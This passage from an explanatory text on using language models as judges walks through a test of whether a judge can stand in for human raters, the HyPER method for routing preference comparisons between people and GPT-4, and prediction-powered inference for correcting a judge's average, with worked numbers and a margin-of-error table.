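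Suppose the judge is closer on 25 of 100 items, the person is closer on another 25, and they tie on 50. Ties count for both, so both shares are 0.75. With the allowance of 0.2 used for experts, the judge has to beat 0.55, and the result is significant ($p$ is about 0.003). With the allowance of 0.1 used for crowdworkers, it has to beat 0.65, and the result isn't significant with 100 items ($p$ is about 0.08). The same performance therefore counts as a win over an expert but not over a crowdworker. This happens because the method weighs quality against cost, so a judge can pass without being as good as an expert.

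The team tried six models on ten datasets. With some form of prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them, but none passed on MT-Bench, the task most like ordinary preference rating. GPT-4o did at least as well there as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of comparisons, but that figure is high only because ties count in its favour. With a plain prompt, no model passed on a set of news summaries, though two did after the researchers added four example ratings. Most models passed on the summaries' coherence and relevance but failed on their factual consistency and fluency.

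GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now old, so newer ones might pass where these failed. A model can also fail because the human data is poor. When the remaining raters disagree a lot, it is hard to show whether the model or the rater set aside is closer to them. Most MT-Bench comparisons had only two expert ratings, so setting one aside left only one for comparison.

The test improves on majority labels because it compares the judge with each person, but it doesn't solve the problem that an item can have several reasonable ratings. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with a choice of options, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer, so it would get a perfect score without reflecting any minority opinion. They suggest a modified version of the test for subjective tasks in which minority views matter.

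### Sending some comparisons to people

A developer can use human ratings for part of a dataset and simulated ratings for the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built HyPER, a system that decides which comparisons to send to people and which to a language model. They developed it on MultiPref, which has both human and GPT-4 judgments.

There were too many possible mixes to train a reward model on each. As an earlier blog post, *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), explains, the team instead trained reward models on a sample of mixes and tested each model on RewardBench. The team described each mix by how many pairs of certain kinds went to people, such as pairs with long prompts or with two very similar answers. It then fitted a regression to predict the RewardBench score from these counts. The team used the regression to estimate the scores of many new mixes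 without training a reward model for each, and picked the mix with the highest estimate.

Reward models trained on the chosen mix of human and GPT-4 judgments did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. The advantage carried over to other preference datasets. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the gain was 2–3%. For MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human judgments was enough to beat a fully human dataset.

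Human ratings helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need human ratings, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. A person could therefore rate responses to a request with two or three conditions, and GPT-4 could rate answers to a simple factual question.

HyPER looks for the mix of human and simulated ratings that produces the best RewardBench score, so any weakness in that benchmark affects which comparisons go to people. It doesn't measure whether the mixed ratings are closer to what people want. The best mix also depends on the model that simulates the ratings. HyPER used GPT-4, and a developer using a stronger model might need people for different prompts. Finding out would require a new set of pairs rated by both people and that model.

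### Correcting a judge's average

HyPER is meant for training data. A developer who only needs an average, such as how often a new model beats an old one, can use prediction-powered inference to combine many simulated ratings with a small number of human ones.

Suppose a judge compares the two models' answers on 10,000 prompts and says that the new model wins 60% of the time. People also rate 500 of these prompts, chosen at random. On those 500, people give the new model 52% of the wins and the judge gives it 58%, so the judge is too generous by 6 points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall result gives the corrected estimate:

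$$60\% + (52\% - 58\%) = 54\%$$

The human ratings alone would have given 52%. The correction uses them only to measure the judge's error. The judge's ratings of all 10,000 prompts show that the 500 rated by humans happened to be slightly harder for the new model than average.

How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the person disagree about individual prompts, even if their averages are close. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for this example, assuming one human rating per prompt and no ties.

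| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 500 human ratings alone | ±4.4 points |
| Corrected estimate, disagreement on 10% of prompts | ±2.9 points |
| Corrected estimate, disagreement on 20% of prompts | ±4.0 points |
| Corrected estimate, disagreement on 30% of prompts | ±4.9 points |

If the judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, combining it with the 500 human ratings gives an estimate about as precise as 1,150 human ratings would give alone. At 30% disagreement, adding the judge makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it. The break-even point in this example is about 24%. AlpacaFarm's judges disagreed with people about 35% of the time, and Qwen3 disagreed with the majority on MT-Bench 28% of the time, so the simple correction may save little or no human work for chatbot preferences. More refined versions give less weight to a judge that often disagrees with people, which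 avoids most of the loss in precision but doesn't produce a gain.

The 500 prompts also have to be a random sample of the 10,000. If people rated only short English prompts, the correction wouldn't account for the judge's errors on long or non-English ones. If they rated only answers from last year's models, it wouldn't account for errors the judge makes only on newer answers. Because the method corrects an average, it doesn't show which of the judge's 10,000 verdicts were wrong. A developer who trained a reward model on those verdicts would still pass the judge's mistakes on to it.

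Prediction-powered inference also can't fix invalid human ratings, because it assumes they are correct. Guerdan and colleagues point out that if forced choices distort the human ratings, the corrected estimate will be distorted too. Errors that most people miss have the same effect. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI checker was right more often than the majority of human raters, so using the human verdicts to correct the checker's estimate of how many sentences were accurate would have moved the estimate towards the less reliable verdicts.
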